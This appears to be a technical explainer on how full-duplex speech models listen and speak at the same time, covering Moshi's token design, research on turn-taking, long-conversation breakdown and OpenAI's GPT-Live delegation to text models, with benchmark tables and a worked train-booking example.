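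Suppose a user says, "I have to be at an office in Leeds by six. The 4:10 takes an hour and thirty-five minutes, the 4:25 takes an hour and ten, and it's a twenty-minute walk from the station. Which train should I get?" The right answer is the 4:25, which arrives at 5:35 and gets the user to the office by 5:55. The 4:10 sounds safer because it leaves first, but it arrives at 5:45, so the user wouldn't reach the office until 6:05.

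If a voice model needs 4.5 seconds to work out an answer and says nothing until it has finished, the user waits more than 20 times as long as the usual pause between two people. GPT-5 took about 4.5 seconds to start answering at its low setting in VERA. During the silence, the user may well ask "Hello?", which a system that uses silence to detect turns would treat as a new turn.

Now suppose the designers allow only one second of silence. The model has to speak with 3.5 seconds of reasoning left, so it gives its first answer: "Get the 4:10, it leaves first and gives you more time." At 173 words a minute, the user hears about ten words of bad advice before the reasoning could have finished. The model can still correct itself if it keeps reasoning while it speaks, but by then the user may be walking to the wrong platform.

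When a question takes longer to reason through than the silence the designers allow, the model must start answering before it has finished reasoning. Allowing a longer silence improves answers to hard questions but slows the conversation.

The model could fill the silence by saying "Let me work that out", but those five words last only 1.7 seconds, leaving another 1.8 seconds of silence before the answer. Covering the 35.9 seconds GPT-5 took at its high setting would require about 100 words of small talk. Longer reasoning therefore has to run in the background during the conversation, which is the purpose of delegation in GPT-Live.

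*Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) provides evidence that speaking interferes with reasoning. Researchers had Step-Audio 2, an open speech model, answer the same 1,000 recorded questions in text alone and in text and speech together. They scored only the text in both cases, so poor pronunciation could not affect the result. When the model also had to speak, it scored 8.2 points lower on short answers and 19.0 points lower when the instructions asked it to reason explicitly. Additional training reduced these losses to 5.0 and 5.8 points, so much of the interference in this model was avoidable.

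It is less clear how much a voice model gains from extra time. Lin and colleagues tested Audio Flamingo 3, another open model, with and without a "thinking" mode. The mode raised the delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but accuracy fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. They took this as a sign that more time would not close the gap, but one model that could hardly ever answer the questions is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. More reasoning did not always help the text models either. GPT-5 scored 11 points lower on the maths questions at its high reasoning setting than at its low one.

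GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released to developers in May 2026, gives better evidence because it can be tested at different reasoning settings. Artificial Analysis lists it at 71.8% on Big Bench Audio with minimal reasoning and 96.6% with high reasoning. The model, questions and recordings are the same both times, so the difference of almost 25 points comes from the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* advertised the new model as scoring 15.2% higher on this test than its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-1.5, but that was true only at the high reasoning setting. With minimal reasoning, the new model scored almost 10 points below the old one's 81.4%. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, the default setting is low because OpenAI wanted to reduce latency in live conversation.

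By December 2026, the conflict between speed and accuracy had become hard to see on this benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 Live answered 98.3% of the questions correctly and produced its first sound after an average of 0.39 seconds. But the puzzles are short and much easier than VERA's maths problems. The timing also stops at the first piece of audio, whatever it contains, as Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains. A model that says "Let me see" after 0.4 seconds and gives the answer five seconds later would get the same time as one that starts its answer after 0.4 seconds.

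## How a model can listen and speak at the same time

OpenAI has not published the internal design of GPT-Live. Several research groups have published full-duplex models, and their papers explain how such a model can work, what is needed to build one and where it tends to fail. GPT-Live may resemble one of these designs, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, released Moshi in 2024 as the first full-duplex language model to hold a spoken conversation in real time. Moshi processes sound 80 milliseconds at a time, no matter who is talking, so unlike a turn-based model, it doesn't need a separate program to detect when a turn ends.

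### What happens in 80 milliseconds

A microphone picks up a continuous sound wave, but a language model works with tokens. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a program called Mimi converts the sound into tokens. It takes 24,000 measurements of the wave per second, cuts them into frames of 80 ms, and replaces the 1,920 measurements in each frame with eight tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a learned list of 2,048 sound patterns. Mimi can also turn eight tokens back into 80 ms of sound.

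The first of the eight tokens mainly records which speech sounds the frame contains. The other seven record how the frame sounds, including the voice, the tone and any background noise. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025), which describes a Japanese version of Moshi, calls the first a semantic token and the rest acoustic tokens.

Moshi keeps the user's audio and its own in parallel streams. Each step has 17 tokens: eight for the user's audio, eight for Moshi's audio and one text token for the word Moshi is saying. Because the streams are separate, the user and Moshi can talk at the same time without their speech getting mixed together.

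Two networks do the work at each step. Write *V*(*s*) for the 17 tokens at step *s*, and *V*(*s*, *k*) for the *k*th of them. A large network, which started out as a text model with 7 billion parameters, reads everything up to the previous step and condenses it into one vector:

*z*(*s*) = Temporal(*V*(0), …, *V*(*s* − 1))

The text token comes straight from this vector. A much smaller network then produces Moshi's eight audio tokens one after another, each from the vector and the tokens already chosen for that step:

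*V*(*s*, *k*) comes from Depth(*z*(*s*), *V*(*s*, 1), …, *V*(*s*, *k* − 1))

This split saves a lot of computation because the large network runs only 12.5 times a second. Without the small network, it would need to run 100 times a second to produce the audio tokens for Moshi's voice alone.

Speech needs only three or four text tokens a second, so about 65% of the text stream is padding, a token that stands for "no new word". Even so, when Défossez and colleagues had two versions of the model continue a three-second recording, the version with the text stream produced an average of 1,920 characters of recognisable speech, compared with 602 for the version without it.

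Nothing in this design is a separate decision about turns. To speak, stay silent, acknowledge or stop, the model only has to produce the right tokens for the next frame. Take the user who pauses for a second before the last word of "Find me a train to Leeds that gets in before six". An ideal model of this kind would behave as follows:

| Moment | User's stream | Model's text stream | Model's audio stream |
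| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user says "gets in before" | Speech | Padding | Near silence |
| The user pauses for one second | Station noise | Padding, 12 or 13 times in a row | Near silence |
| The user says "six" | Speech | Padding | Near silence |
| A few frames later | Station noise | End of padding, then "The" | The start of "The" |
| The user says "mhmm" during the answer | "Mhmm" | The next word | Speech continues |
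| The user says "no, five" | Speech | Padding | Speech stops |
| The user starts a long explanation | Speech | "Mhm", then padding | A short "mhm" |

The model can react quickly because a new frame of the user's sound reaches it every 80 ms. Moshi takes at least 160 ms to react, one frame to collect the sound and another because its acoustic tokens lag a frame behind the semantic ones. In practice it takes about 200 ms, close to the usual gap between turns when two people talk.

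Moshi fell far short of the ideal in the table. In published results from Full-Duplex-Bench, a standard test of such models, it started talking during 98.5% of the pauses testers had built into synthetic speech. Short frames give a model many chances to make this mistake. If a model had a 1% chance of wrongly starting to speak at each frame, independently of the others, it would speak during about 12% of one-second pauses. At 5% per frame, it would speak during nearly half. Real models' choices are not independent from frame to frame, but the calculation shows how reliable each choice has to be.

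### Feeding the user's voice to a model that is talking

The user's frames keep arriving while the model is talking, and the model has to process them without garbling its own sentence. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) describes three ways to do this. The simplest is interleaving, which alternates short pieces of the user's audio and the model's audio in a single sequence. This doubles the sequence's length and fills much of it with silence. Channel fusion, which Moshi uses, merges the vectors for both sides at each step, so the sequence doesn't get longer. Cross-attention keeps the user's audio in a separate memory, which the model accesses through extra layers while generating its own words.

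Lu and colleagues compared channel fusion with cross-attention by building each into the same small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and training both versions the same way. They did not build an interleaved version.

| | Channel fusion | Cross-attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct spoken answers, LLaMA Questions | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| Correct spoken answers, TriviaQA | 18.1% | 8.0% |
| Correct spoken answers, WebQuestions | 28.0% | 18.4% |
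| Responded to the user's interruption | 72% | 32% |
| Time to stop after an interruption | 0.74 s | 1.18 s |
| Carried on after the user's backchannel | 96% | 86% |
| Time to reply after a finished turn | 0.34 s | 0.16 s |

Channel fusion did better on nearly everything. Cross-attention replied sooner, but that is a mixed blessing, since the model sometimes talked over the user.

Cross-attention was clearly better only when a model failed to stop for an interruption. In those cases, the channel fusion model often produced nonsense that seemed to mix the user's words into its own sentence. If the user said "no, I meant Leicester" over a list of trains to Leeds, it might continue with a jumble of both cities. The cross-attention model usually finished its original answer coherently. Lu and colleagues base this on reading examples and give no count. The advantage also matters less because the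 cross-attention model responded to fewer than half as many interruptions as the channel fusion model. The researchers tested only one small model, and the tradeoff could be different in a larger one.

The way the researchers trained the models to stop when interrupted also made a large difference. They gave the channel fusion model explicit tokens to mark an interruption, and training examples in which it stopped speaking after varying delays of 320 to 960 ms. Without the tokens, its response rate fell from 72% to 56%. With a fixed delay, it fell to 58% or 67%, depending on the length of the delay.

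Advanced Voice Mode stopped reading whenever Emma said "oui". The 96% result shows that even a small full-duplex model can learn to talk through such sounds. Moshi resumed what it was saying in only 6% of the same trials.

### Converting a turn-based model

Moshi took a lot of data and computing power to train. Its creators first trained the underlying text model on 2.1 trillion tokens, then trained the whole system on 7 million hours of audio. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues list the hardware as 1,016 Nvidia H100 processors in *moshika pytorch bf16*, the model's download page. Moshi still answers questions poorly. On VoiceBench, a test of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following by voice, it scored 30.0 out of 100, while Qwen3-Omni, a much newer turn-based model, scored 86.8.

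Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *D2*, a study of whether a capable turn-based model could learn to listen while speaking without losing its other abilities. They treat full-duplex speech as ordinary dialogue with extremely short turns. The user's turn is the latest 80 ms of sound, and the model's turn is the next 80 ms of its own audio, which is often silence.

The conversion has two stages. Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder normally uses later sounds to interpret earlier ones, but in a live conversation those later sounds haven't happened yet. The researchers therefore first trained a copy of the encoder to imitate the original's output using only the sound available so far. They then trained the language model on about 680 hours of audio arranged in short chunks, with special tokens for starting a response and for stopping when interrupted.

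Start and stop tokens are rare and padding is very common, so a model can score well in training by almost always predicting silence. To prevent this, the researchers weighted errors on start and stop tokens 20 times as heavily as errors on ordinary words, and errors on padding one-twentieth as heavily. Removing both adjustments from a converted version of a smaller model, LLaMA-Omni 2, cut its reply rate from 100% to 62.2% of the user's finished turns.

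The main results are below, along with those of other full-duplex models that Chang and colleagues ran through the same tests. "Pauses respected" is the share of the user's mid-sentence pauses during which the model stayed silent.

| Model | Chunk | Replied after a finished turn | Latency | Pauses respected | VoiceBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Omni, converted | 80 ms | 99.2% | 0.52 s | 21.3% | 70.1 |
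| Qwen3-Omni, converted | 1,040 ms | 100% | 1.38 s | 61.6% | 73.0 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2, converted | 100 ms | 100% | 0.75 s | 74.5% | 34.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 1,000 ms | 75.6% | 1.92 s | 91.2% | 61.0 |
| PersonaPlex | 80 ms | 99.2% | 0.35 s | 31.9% | 32.7 |
| Moshi | 80 ms | 100% | 0.62 s | 0.0% | 30.0 |

The converted Qwen3-Omni was the most capable full-duplex model in the comparison, but it scored 16.7 points lower on VoiceBench than before conversion. Its score for following instructions fell the most, from 80.7 to 37.2. Longer chunks recovered only about three points overall, so most of the loss came from something other than the short frames. The lower scores are one reason a company might pair a full-duplex voice model with a stronger text model, as OpenAI later did through delegation.

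The model's worst fault was interrupting users when they paused. With 80 ms chunks, it started talking during 78.7% of pauses. A system that treats every half-second of silence as the end of a turn might do no worse. With chunks of about a second, the share fell to 38.4%, but the wait for a reply rose to 1.38 seconds. Chunk length probably doesn't fully explain the interruptions, even though shorter chunks give a model more chances to interrupt. LLaMA-Omni 2 stayed silent during about three-quarters of the pauses with 100 ms chunks, and longer chunks made no consistent difference. Both models were trained on the same kinds of constructed conversation, so the reason probably lies in the models themselves.

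### Adding turn-taking with little training

In *An LLM Is All You Need* (November 2026), Chen, He and colleagues also started from Qwen3-Omni but froze all 30 billion of its parameters. They trained only 97 million new ones, which process Mimi's audio tokens and adjust the frozen model's behaviour. The training took about 30 hours on one Nvidia B200 processor. Moshi's cluster would have used as many processor-hours in about two minutes, though its H100s are older and slower, and the comparison leaves out the audio training that Qwen3-Omni had already received.

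In their system, the model makes an explicit choice in each 80 ms frame by producing one token, which can be part of a word, a pause of a set length, or a signal that it is ending or starting its turn to speak. A separate speech model turns the words into sound. It receives each word 240 ms before it has to say it, because without some lead time it often said the wrong word.

Simple rules limit the model's choices. When silent, it can only stay silent or start speaking. Once it is talking, it can say the next word, pause or end its turn. If it pauses, the system fills in the silence, and the model makes no further choice until the pause ends. These rules prevent sequences that never appeared in training, such as a stray word in the middle of listening, which could disrupt everything the model generates next.

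The model learned in four stages, first to read the audio tokens, then to time pauses in its own speech, then to take turns on a shared timeline, and finally to handle interruptions and backchannels. In the later stages, the researchers penalised the model when its word choices differed from the previous version's, so it could learn when to speak without changing much of what it said.

The resulting model broke into 17.0% of the synthetic pauses, far fewer than any other open model in the comparison. The next best, PersonaPlex, broke into 58.4%. The model still replied after 99.7% of finished turns, with a latency of 0.44 seconds. In the backchannel test, it used a backchannel about once every 14 seconds, compared with once every 40 seconds for PersonaPlex.

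It handled interruptions less well. When the user cut in, it responded to what they had said in 42% of trials, while an older system called Freeze-Omni did so in 72%. After a backchannel from the user, it resumed its sentence only 24% of the time, so Emma would probably have had trouble with it too. It got 26% of a set of 50 spoken tasks right, compared with 70% for OpenAI's turn-based GPT-Realtime. GPT-Realtime also spoke during only 1% of the synthetic pauses, though it took 1.47 seconds to reply after a finished turn.

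Small differences between these studies mean little. PersonaPlex respected 32% of synthetic pauses when Chang and colleagues tested it, 42% in the published results that Chen and colleagues used, and 69% in *DiffuPlex* (Kim, 2026). The model is nominally the same each time, so the test setup can matter as much as the model's design. Chen and colleagues' model leads the other open models by a wide margin in their own comparison, but that margin might shrink in someone else's.

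### Why suitable recordings are scarce

A model learns when to speak from recorded conversations, but most recordings are poorly suited to this. A podcast or film usually mixes everyone into one track, so when two voices overlap, the developer can't easily tell which sound came from whom. A full-duplex model needs separate, clean streams to train on, one for the side it will play and another for the user. The ideal recording has a separate channel for each speaker, with interruptions, hesitations and "mhmm"s left in.

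None of Moshi's 7 million hours of audio came in this form. Défossez and colleagues first used the recordings with everyone mixed together, which taught the model about speech but not about conversation. They then ran software that estimates who is speaking when, and used its output to split each recording into two streams, one for a chosen speaker and one for everyone else. Speech in the two streams never overlapped, and each stream was perfectly silent whenever its speaker wasn't talking, whereas real microphones always pick up some sound.

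The researchers took real overlapping speech from Fisher, a collection of 2,000 hours of American telephone calls with each side on its own channel. Their main collection was 3,500 times as large. The calls had telephone sound quality, so they had to use another model to fill in the missing high frequencies.

Telephone chats between strangers don't teach a model to be a helpful assistant either, so the final training stage used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue. A text model, instructed to include backchannels, wrote conversations between Moshi and a user, and a speech synthesiser voiced both parts. Moshi always had the voice of one actor, who had recorded monologues in more than 70 styles, while the user's voice changed between conversations. The synthesiser had learned from 170 hours of real conversations recorded on separate channels.

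The 2026 studies use similar methods, and most start from ordinary turn-based conversations. To create an interruption, Chen and colleagues move the user's next question forward so that it begins 35 to 70% of the way through the model's answer. The two voices overlap for 0.8 to 1.3 seconds before the answer breaks off. Lu and colleagues also have a text model write interruptions that respond to a particular phrase, and time them so that the user cuts in only after the model has said that phrase. If the model says "the 4:25 gets in at 5:35", the user might break in with "is that one direct?" For backchannels, they insert a word from a prepared list.

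The rules used to generate artificial conversations limit how varied they can be. Chen and colleagues had only 701 dialogues in which the model uses backchannels, and repeated each one eight times. They say they don't know how well the habit carries over to other conversations. Their model also broke into 26.7% of pauses in recordings of real people, compared with 17.0% in synthetic speech. One would expect a higher rate with real speech from a model that learned mostly from synthetic voices, but the pauses in the two sets may also differ in other ways.

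Training only on clean audio also causes problems. Chen and colleagues trained an early version on noiseless audio, then tested it with the faint hiss of a quiet room added to the user's channel. Its average score for answering questions fell from 4.31 to 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. The hiss reached the model at every frame, including when it was supposed to answer. Training with background noise largely fixed the problem. Défossez and colleagues also added noise, along with a faint, delayed copy of Moshi's own voice in the user's stream. A microphone near a loudspeaker picks up the model's speech, and the model must not mistake it for the user's.

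More real data is becoming available. Kim trained DiffuPlex on Seamless Interaction, a large collection of face-to-face conversations between pairs of people. But Chang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they built conversations from turn-based ones because high-quality public recordings for full-duplex training were still limited.

### Predicting several frames at once

Unlike a turn-based model, which does nothing between turns, a full-duplex model has to keep running even when nobody is speaking. It also has to finish processing each frame before the next one arrives, or the delay keeps growing. The converted Qwen3-Omni needed 56.9 ms of computation for every 80 ms of conversation, on a processor serving only one user. That is fast enough, but it would be an expensive way to serve millions of people.

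Much of this work is predictable. In 38 hours of recorded telephone calls, Kim found that only one person was talking during 95.3% of the speech. If the user has just begun a long story, the model's next several frames will most likely be silence. DiffuPlex exploits this by predicting up to 16 frames, or 1.28 seconds, of both the user's and the model's audio in one pass through the large network.

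The system then plays the prediction only up to the point where the model's confidence drops. Meanwhile, it compares what the user says with what the model predicted. If the model has predicted eight frames of its own silence and the user unexpectedly asks "Are you still there?" after three, the system discards the remaining five and runs the large network again with the new sound, but it can't take back anything it has already played.

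Kim added this to a version of PersonaPlex and tried two settings. The cautious one skips ahead only while the model expects to stay silent. The bolder one also skips ahead while the model is talking. Listeners rated how natural the speech sounded and how well the conversation went, both on a five-point scale:

| | Original model | Cautious setting | Bolder setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frames per pass | 1 | 1.91 | 2.23 |
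| Overall speed-up | none | 1.46 times | 1.59 times |
| Naturalness of speech | 3.93 | 3.92 | 3.54 |
| Quality of conversation | 4.09 | 4.08 | 4.07 |
| Time to reply after a finished turn | 0.12 s | 0.17 s | 0.16 s |

The speed-up is smaller than the number of frames per pass suggests because each pass does more work. The model uses less processor time, which could let a company serve more conversations with the same hardware, but it doesn't reply any sooner.

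The cautious setting seems the better trade-off, since it provides most of the saving with no audible loss. The bolder one makes the voice sound worse because the model has to predict a future frame's acoustic tokens before generating the semantic token that would normally guide them.

Without the check on the user's actual speech, the cautious setting took 0.44 seconds to reply instead of 0.17. Kim also tried the cruder shortcut of skipping frames and playing silence whenever the model seemed to be listening. At one setting this doubled the speed, but the model used less than a third as many backchannels, because it was often skipping frames when it should have said "mhmm".

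### Why long conversations strain these models

At 12.5 steps a second, a ten-minute conversation takes 7,500 steps. Each step has 17 tokens, so Moshi would handle 127,500 tokens, while a transcript of ten minutes of continuous English speech would need only about 1,800 to 2,400. Steps continue during silence, so a user who asks for a recipe and then cooks without talking for ten minutes adds another 7,500 steps. DiffuPlex's faster generation doesn't shorten the history, because the model still adds every frame to it.

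At each step, a transformer adds vectors to a key-value cache, which its attention mechanism reads at every later step. If the cache keeps growing, each new step takes more memory and time, and the 80 ms deadline gets harder to meet. Moshi and PersonaPlex avoid this by keeping only the latest 3,000 steps, or four minutes. Other models keep everything until the cache is full.

Neither approach has worked well so far. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of four open models, each in 90 simulated ten-minute conversations. Moshi failed to respond to 12.7% of the simulated user's turns in the eighth minute and 70.2% in the ninth. The researchers cut short 96.7% of its conversations because it had stopped answering. PersonaPlex kept talking, but the quality of what it said fell from 4.90 to 1.08 on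 a five-point scale. MiniCPM-o 4.5 stayed coherent, but its typical response time rose from 0.39 to 1.89 seconds, and two-thirds of its conversations also ended early.

In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) ran five models for longer and traced some of these failures to the length of the model's window. In one example, the model was coherent at first, kept repeating a phrase at six minutes, fell silent at nine and produced gibberish at 13. When the researchers changed the size of the window in Moshi and PersonaPlex, silence set in after about 1.6 times the window's length and gibberish after about 2.7 times, or roughly six and a half and 11 minutes with the normal four-minute window. Gibberish appeared on much the same schedule when the models heard only silence, so the content of the conversation could not have caused it.

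The trigger was the loss of the first entry in the cache. Every run ended in gibberish when the researchers let the window drop that entry, but none did when they kept it and let everything else slide as usual. For each other early entry they tried keeping instead, at least one run failed. Their explanation is that each training example started with an empty cache, so the models always had a first entry and came to depend on it. Kyutai's public code for further training works this way, but it isn't known whether the original training did.

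Repetition has a different cause. A model is more likely to say a word it has just said, and a full-duplex model often says "yeah" and "okay". The researchers showed this effect by inserting "purple" into the models' recent output. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it afterward.

They combined two repairs, neither of which needs new training. One keeps the first cache entry, and the other makes recently used words less likely. In recorded conversations of up to an hour, the share of runs with each failure changed as follows:

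| | Moshi before | Moshi after | PersonaPlex before | PersonaPlex after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Repetition | 65% | 0% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Prolonged silence | 100% | 7.5% | 85% | 47.5% |

PersonaPlex still fell silent for long periods in nearly half the runs. The repairs also do little to improve memory. If a user mentions a nut allergy in the first minute and asks for a recipe in the tenth, the allergy will have left the model's context window long before the request.

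Kim, Lee and colleagues tried to preserve some of that older information. Their method keeps the recent conversation in full and compresses the rest into a much smaller set of vectors. This cut the growth of the cache by 92 to 96% in the three models they adapted. The models broke down with extra training alone, but adding the compression kept them coherent for 20 minutes, twice as long as any conversation they had trained on.

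For the extra training, the researchers needed good examples of late-conversation behaviour from models that were bad at it. They had each model talk in segments of about two minutes, starting each segment afresh with a written summary of the conversation so far. They then trained the model to behave the same way in one unbroken conversation. A company could also use such restarts in a product, but a written summary would lose most of what the user's voice had conveyed beyond the words.

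## From a delayed prototype to GPT-Live, March to September 2026

OpenAI missed the first-quarter target for its new audio model by a little over three months. The model first appeared in news reports as a faulty prototype, then in the settings of some people's ChatGPT apps, and finally as GPT-Live. OpenAI has continued to change it since the release:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March | The Information reports that the prototype, BiDi, breaks down after several minutes of talk |
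| 7 May | OpenAI releases GPT-Realtime-2, a different voice model, to developers |
| 23 June | Testers describe "Bidi 1" in the ChatGPT app |
| 8 July | GPT-Live becomes ChatGPT's default voice feature |
| 23 July | GPT-Live reaches the ChatGPT desktop app |
| 9 September | GPT-Live gains access to newer text models |
| 10 September | Developers get GPT-Live-1 |
| 23 September | GPT-Live gains plugins and works in ChatGPT Work |
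| 15 October | GPT-Live-1.1 reaches ChatGPT |
| 19 November | Developers get GPT-Live-1.1 |

### The BiDi prototype

In March 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a model called BiDi, short for "bidirectional". According to a summary by the Korean technology site DigitalToday, BiDi processed the user's voice continuously and could adjust its reply when the user cut in. In the summary's example, a customer service caller who is returning a product interrupts to ask for an exchange instead. The existing model would stop and seem confused, while BiDi could move straight to the exchange.

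The Information's sources said the prototype could malfunction or start speaking in an abnormal voice after several minutes of conversation. The Information also reported that the release could slip past the second quarter, and GPT-Live came out eight days into the third.

Open full-duplex models such as Moshi also break down after several minutes. BiDi may have had the same problem, but OpenAI has not explained what went wrong, and other faults could produce the same symptoms.

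By July, OpenAI seems to have fixed the worst of the prototype's fault. In the launch tests, people talked to GPT-Live for five to ten minutes at a time, probably long enough to expose it. Much longer conversations are harder to judge. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* says a conversation may end when it reaches a maximum session length or the model's context limit, but gives neither figure.

### GPT-Realtime-2 and the June tests

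The first new voice model OpenAI released after the March report was GPT-Realtime-2, not BiDi. It came out on 7 May for developers only, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2, Real-Time Translation and Whisper Audio APIs* noted that the upgrade to ChatGPT's own voice was still in development.

GPT-Realtime-2 does its own reasoning, at one of five levels that the developer chooses. It can fill the wait by saying "let me check that" before the main answer, and it can say what it is doing when it uses a tool, such as a calendar. It can use several tools at once. OpenAI also raised its context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. It charged $32 per million audio input tokens and $64 per million audio output tokens.

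OpenAI also released two specialised models the same day. GPT-Realtime-Translate translates speech in more than 70 languages into speech in 13 and costs $0.034 a minute. GPT-Realtime-Whisper transcribes speech as people talk and costs $0.017 a minute.

OpenAI was therefore working on two ways to reconcile quick replies with careful reasoning. GPT-Realtime-2 combines both in one model and lets the developer choose the balance, while GPT-Live splits them between two models.

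BiDi became publicly known in June. TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased features in apps, found code that described "Bidi 1" as the next generation of voice, and on 23 June it posted the first tests. Android Authority's *ChatGPT leak reveals new Bidi 1 voice model* (2026) collected the findings. Some users could select Bidi 1 in the app's settings, next to the standard and advanced voices. When a tester interrupted its count to ten and asked it to count backwards, it switched at once. It said things like "okay" when the user slowed down, stayed quiet during longer pauses, and reportedly kept track of long conversations.

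These were early impressions from a few enthusiasts, but the features they described match those OpenAI later announced. The release had been predicted for that same week but came about two weeks later than that. Willison, who also had access before the launch, had used the model in the iPhone app for a few weeks by 8 July and called it "very impressive".

### What OpenAI says about GPT-Live's design

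OpenAI released two versions on 8 July. GPT-Live-1 became the default for people on the paid Go, Plus and Pro plans, and GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. OpenAI attributes the improvement over Advanced Voice Mode to two architectural changes.

The first is continuous interaction. GPT-Live takes in sound while it produces sound, and many times a second it decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. OpenAI doesn't give the exact rate, but Moshi, which makes comparable choices for each frame of audio, does so 12.5 times a second. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) adds that the models can follow pauses and changes in the user's pace. According to OpenAI, the same design gives GPT-Live a better sense of time and lets it translate live, which requires talking while the other person is still talking.

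The second change is that GPT-Live handles the conversation but delegates anything that needs a web search, longer reasoning or several steps of work to a text model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. Users could choose between Instant, Medium and High. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains that Instant used the quick version of GPT-5.5, while Medium and High used the version that reasons before it answers. The free GPT-Live-1 mini could call only the quick version. The voice model and the text model share the context of the conversation but run as separate services.

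OpenAI has not disclosed the number of parameters, the training data or the response time.

LiveKit, which makes tools for real-time audio and has connected them to GPT-Live, says that a developer's program can no longer start, cancel or cut short a reply, as it could with OpenAI's earlier voice models. The model starts and ends its own turns. A program can stop playing the audio to the user, but the model keeps generating speech until it ends its turn. The program can also add to the model's context during a conversation, but it can't remove anything. Developers gave up a good deal of control in return for smoother turn-taking, which may not suit a call centre that must read out a legal notice word for word.

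Because the two models are separate, OpenAI can replace the text model without retraining the voice model. At launch, it promised to keep the text model up to date, but it was slow to do so at first. GPT-5.6 Sol was due for public release on 9 July, the day after GPT-Live, according to Thurrott (2026). Voice users did not get GPT-5.6 until 9 September, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced it along with GPT-6 Astra, then six days old. OpenAI also replaced the three voice settings with the model and reasoning controls already used for text.

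Two weeks later, the delay had fallen to one day. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*, reported on 23 September that voice could now use GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released the day before. GPT-Live-1 itself did not change during this time.

### One question from start to finish

The version for developers, which OpenAI released on 10 September, provides the best account of how delegation works. A developer can let OpenAI's servers manage the exchange between the voice model and the text model, or manage it in their own program. The second option shows each step more clearly, because the program has to pass everything from one model to the other.

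Suppose a travel company has built such a program, and a caller asks about a train, then corrects the day while the search is running. The steps below follow OpenAI's developer guide to delegation:

| Step | What the caller says or hears | What the program does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | "Is there a direct train to Leeds on Friday that gets in before six?" | Receives a running transcript of the call |
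| Hand-over | | Receives a signal that the voice model wants help, then sends the transcript to the text model |
| Waiting | "Let me look that up." The caller and the voice model go on talking. | Sends the voice model a silent note: "Checking Friday trains. Nothing booked." |
| Change | "Sorry, I meant Thursday." | Marks the Friday search as out of date and starts one for Thursday |
| Old result | Nothing | Receives the Friday trains and discards them |
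| New result | "Yes, the 4:25 is direct and gets you in at 5:35." | Sends the voice model the Thursday result, marked as something to say aloud |

The hand-over signal contains an identification number and a time, but not the question. The program, or the text model it calls, has to infer the caller's request from the transcript. Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice assistants, does this by sending the text model everything the two sides have said since the last hand-over. If no answer comes within two minutes, Pipecat by default stops waiting and sends the voice model a message that the work could not be completed.

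The text model therefore works from a transcript of the call, without the audio, so it misses the caller's tone of voice, as in the cascaded system of 2023. OpenAI also warns that the transcripts can contain mistakes and unfinished phrases. If "Leeds" is transcribed as "Leith", the program will search for the wrong trains, however capable the text model is.

Text comes back either as "commentary", which the voice model is meant to say aloud, or as "thinking", which it is meant to use as context without saying. Each message can have at most 500 tokens, roughly 375 English words or two minutes of speech, though the program can send several. OpenAI cautions that "thinking" text can influence what the model says later, so a program shouldn't put secrets in it.

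The voice model puts commentary into its own words, which makes the answer fit the conversation. Any change in wording is mostly harmless for a train time, but it could matter for the exact terms of a refund. OpenAI advises developers who need precise wording to play the audio themselves.

A careless program would fail when the caller changes Friday to Thursday. The voice model receives the correction immediately and can stop talking, but interrupting the speech doesn't stop the search. OpenAI leaves it to the developer to cancel any work in progress and discard the old result. If the program does neither, the voice model may receive a list of Friday trains just after the caller has asked about Thursday. Because it also received the correction, it might detect the mismatch, but only if the list mentions the day.

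A mistaken action is worse than a mistaken search because the program has to undo it. If the program has already booked a Friday seat, it must cancel the seat and check that the cancellation went through before the voice model tells the caller it is canceled. OpenAI also recommends testing separately whether the booking exists and whether the caller heard about it, because the text model can finish its work while the caller is talking over the answer.

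Example code in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) shows how little has to pass between the models. It connects GPT-Live-1 to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so that a software engineer can ask questions about a project aloud. The program gives Codex the conversation so far and asks it to answer the latest question in "two short spoken sentences". Codex can read the project's files but can't change them. Only its answer goes back to GPT-Live-1, as commentary, however much code Codex has read.

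Developers can also have a program start work before the voice model sends it a request. The transcript arrives in fragments while the caller is still talking, so the program could look up Friday trains as soon as "Leeds on Friday" appears. This saves time when the guess is right, but the search may be incomplete if the caller then adds "or Thursday".

In ChatGPT, OpenAI controls the voice model, the text model and the program that connects them. The steps are probably similar, but OpenAI has not published what the text model receives.

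### How researchers have linked a speech model to a text model

Research groups have built systems on the same principle and published how they work. MoshiRAG, which researchers from Kyutai and elsewhere presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, connects Moshi to an outside text model. *Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MoshiRAG and proposes another way to return the answer.

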